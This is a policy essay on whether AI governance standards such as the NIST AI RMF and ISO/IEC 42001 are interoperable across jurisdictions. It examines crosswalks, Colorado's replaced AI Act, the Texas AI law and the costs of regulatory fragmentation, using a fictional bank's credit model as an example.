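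Fuelle makes a more modest claim in her July 2024 interview with the Responsible AI Institute. She says that Credo AI's library of risks and controls helps companies build "non-brittle AI governance structures" with which they can operate in multiple markets and jurisdictions. "Non-brittle" presumably means that a company doesn't have to rebuild its governance structure whenever a country passes a new law. Companies could have that benefit even if no government recognized another's standards.

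Interoperability could mean at least three things here:

- Shared vocabulary: people in different countries mean roughly the same thing by "risk assessment" or "human oversight".
- Reusable evidence: a document or test result that a company prepared for one set of rules also helps it to meet another.
- Legal recognition: authorities in one jurisdiction give a company legal credit for following a standard from elsewhere.

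Gamboa's post includes both a common language for minimum expectations and reassurance about regulators, without distinguishing them. The first is a matter of vocabulary, but the second comes close to promising legal recognition, which is much harder to get.

### American, British and European routes

In a June 2024 article, Gamboa and colleagues compare how the UK, the EU and the US approach AI standards. The UK focuses on international standards from ISO and works through its national body, BSI. The EU works mostly through its own standards organizations: CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI. In the US, NIST acts as a convener, a role it shares with the American National Standards Institute, and is not strictly a standards body.

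The article concludes that approaches "may vary slightly" but that the bodies share the goals of safety, interoperability and competition. That is a fair description of how the documents get written, but the legal differences are larger. The EU attaches a presumption of conformity to its harmonized standards. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK as having avoided new AI legislation and asking existing regulators to apply five general principles. A British company that follows an ISO standard may impress its regulator, but the UK has no AI Act that the standard could help it comply with.

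The June article also notes that the European bodies have to reflect EU legislation, principles and values, which is a reason to expect their standards to differ from ISO's. It predicted that joint committees would keep the two sets of standards aligned. By late 2025 this looked less likely. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that geopolitical tension was contributing to less collaboration between CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC.

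### What a crosswalk can and cannot prove

Crosswalks, tables that match the provisions of one framework to those of another, are the main practical tool for reusing evidence. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists several for the AI RMF, including ones with Japanese, Singaporean and Korean guidance. The Japanese project began with terminology in April 2024 and moved on to concepts that September. For the EU, the page has only a January 2023 illustration that covers the proposed AI Act, among other documents, and nothing on the harmonized standards.

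The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 is on the same page, but Microsoft provided it. NIST's staff check that a submission reflects the AI RMF accurately. NIST also warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean that it endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. The table uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company should check the clauses against the published standard.

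Three rows show how far the fictional bank could get with its credit model:

| NIST AI RMF | Matched parts of ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence the bank could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.4: transparent policies and controls establish the risk management process and its outcomes | 6.1.2 AI risk assessment; 6.1.3 and 8.3 AI risk treatment | Risk criteria, risk assessment and treatment plan |
| Govern 1.5: the organization plans monitoring and periodic review of that process, with clear roles and a set frequency | 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4, on repeating risk assessments, treating risks and assessing impacts | Dated reassessments of the credit model |
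| Measure 2.11: the organization evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results | B.5.4 and B.5.5, on assessing impacts on individuals, groups and society | Rejection rates by age group and the impact assessment |

Govern 1.4 is a good match, especially if the bank already conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, because it then has most of what Govern 1.4 describes. If the bank started with the NIST AI RMF instead, it may have a good risk process but no statement of applicability and no record that the designated managers approved the remaining risk, both of which an ISO auditor would want.

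The match for Govern 1.5 is weaker. The three clauses require the bank to repeat its assessments and treat the risks it finds, whereas Govern 1.5 is about reviewing both the risk management process and its outcomes. The bank could reassess the credit model every six months with a method that never detects any risks. Its best evidence for Govern 1.5 would be the minutes of top management's review of the whole management system under clause 9.3. NIST's copy of the crosswalk cites that clause in other rows but not in this one, so an employee who relied on this row alone might leave the minutes out.

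NIST's Measure 2.11 calls for test results, such as the bank's rejection rates by age group, while the impact assessment describes how a rejection affects someone who needs a car for work. Completing one doesn't complete the other, so the bank needs to do both, but it can put them in the same file.

The table also contains small errors, such as labeling B.2.2 "AI policy" in one place and "Customers" in another. These are easy to correct, but they are a reminder that a crosswalk is somebody's interpretation of two documents. A compliance team can use it to find the relevant provisions but still has to read both.

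### Legal credit in Colorado and Texas

Two American states have written the NIST AI RMF or a related document into their statutes, though one has since removed it, so state law is a useful test of legal recognition.

The Colorado General Assembly passed the more ambitious law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which required a reasonable risk management program from companies that used high-risk AI systems. To judge whether a program was reasonable, authorities were to consider the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework at least as strict as the act, along with factors such as the company's size. A company that met all its duties under that part of the act, including impact assessments and notices to consumers, would get a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. Following ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore have helped with one of several duties, but would not have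 been enough to get the presumption.

The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, after the federal government and industry complained that the original was too prescriptive, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the compulsory risk management program and does not mention NIST or ISO. It focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them, and on letting them correct errors and ask for a human review. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027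 as the date.

A company that adopted the NIST AI RMF to prepare for Colorado's 2024 law no longer gets legal credit for doing so, but some of the work is still useful. If the bank rejects a Colorado applicant with the help of its model, it will have 30 days to explain the model's role in plain language. It must also keep records for at least three years. Good documentation makes both easier. The bank can avoid sending a second letter by using the notice that federal credit law already requires, provided that the notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

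Colorado's officials are still willing to use outside standards that are specific enough. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require companies to follow recognized standards for making online notices accessible to people with disabilities, and names a version of the international Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. A state can adopt a standard like that without much argument because the requirements for an accessible web page are fairly clear, and much more widely agreed on than those for a fair credit model.

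Texas gives companies limited legal credit for following a common framework. Its AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework. The NIST AI RMF itself would presumably qualify, and there is a reasonable case that ISO/IEC 42001 would too. This can spare a company a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured.

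But the statute gives the same protection to a company that discovers a violation through testing or feedback from others, even if it follows no framework. Companies also get 60 days to fix a problem before the attorney general can sue. The fictional bank might never need the defense in a discrimination case, because Texas treats a federally insured bank as complying with the statute's discrimination section if it follows banking law.

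The EU's presumption of conformity is considerably stronger than what Texas offers, because it puts the burden of proof on the authorities from the start. In Texas, a framework matters only once there is a violation to excuse. However, Texas accepts any internationally recognized framework, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help a company a little there. The same certificate brings no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, so it has almost no legal value in the EU.

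### What fragmentation costs

Faveri, Shank and two co-authors argued for interoperability in an April 2025 article and a longer report that November. Google's philanthropic arm paid for the report, and one of the four works for Armilla AI, which sells AI assessments and insurance. Large technology companies and assessment firms both stand to gain from common rules, so the evidence on costs needs careful checking.

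The report defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for example when several countries refer to the same standard. It also covers technical interoperability, the separate problem of whether systems can connect and exchange data. The fragmentation it describes includes conflicting approaches in the EU, the UK, the US and China, as well as the large number of voluntary instruments. Faveri and colleagues cite more than 600 "soft law" programs and more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects.

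The number of standards makes compliance harder to simplify, because every new one is another document to read. But the totals exaggerate the problem. Many of the 1,400 standards cover different subjects, and a bank with a credit model would have no reason to read most of them. Two laws with contradictory requirements would be far worse than a hundred standards about unrelated technologies.

The evidence on costs is thin. The April article cites a 2023 finding from APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11% to 44% a year. That wide range describes potential trade, not compliance spending, and it does not isolate the effect of ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF or any other standard. The argument that fragmentation hurts small companies most is plausible, since a large company can afford separate systems and lawyers for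 each market, but the article does not quantify this.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that Colorado has not published any quantitative analysis of what its rules will cost businesses. The Chamber is a lobby group that wants the rules loosened, but the analysis it is asking for would be useful to everyone.

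The April article proposes four remedies:

- Governments should refer to international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 in their own laws.
- Standards bodies should develop open technical standards through which AI systems can communicate.
- Several countries should test common approaches together in supervised trials, and produce more crosswalks.
- Trade agreements should include provisions on AI governance.

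The first is the closest to what Gamboa and Fuelle had in mind, and Colorado's experience is discouraging. The state named ISO/IEC 42001 in its law, but repealed the provision two years later, before anyone could use it, after the politics changed. The standard itself was unchanged. A company that plans around legal recognition therefore depends on legislators as well as on standards.

### The case for different rules

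Faveri and colleagues want AI rules to be "coherent" rather than identical, so that products and proof of compliance can cross borders even where the laws differ. Their model is the standard shipping container, which fits on ships and trucks in countries that have different speed limits and drive on different sides of the road.

The analogy works well for vocabulary and the format of evidence. Regulators in Texas and France could both accept a test report that presents error rates by age group in a common format. The analogy works less well for deciding which error rates are acceptable, because that is more like deciding what may go inside the container, which each country decides for itself.

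Texas and the EU show why a common answer may not be possible. Under Texas's AI law, a disparity between groups is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate, so the bank's seven-point gap might cause it no trouble. The EU's AI Act is meant to protect applicants' fundamental rights whatever the bank intended. A single international standard could set a strict limit, which Texas has chosen not to require, or let the company set the limit, which would give European applicants less protection than their legislators wanted. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide, probably in part because an international standard has to be acceptable to jurisdictions that disagree.

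A jurisdiction that wants stricter protection has a good reason to depart from the international standard, so the extra cost to companies is not simply waste. The jurisdiction can still reduce that cost by accepting work companies have already done, where that work is good enough. Colorado's 2024 law sensibly let a company reuse an impact assessment done for another law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". The company had to do more only where Colorado required more. The law was replaced before it came into force, so nobody knows how often the state would have found such assessments similar enough. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, points out that the replacement gives people limited rights, exempts many industries and does not let individuals sue.
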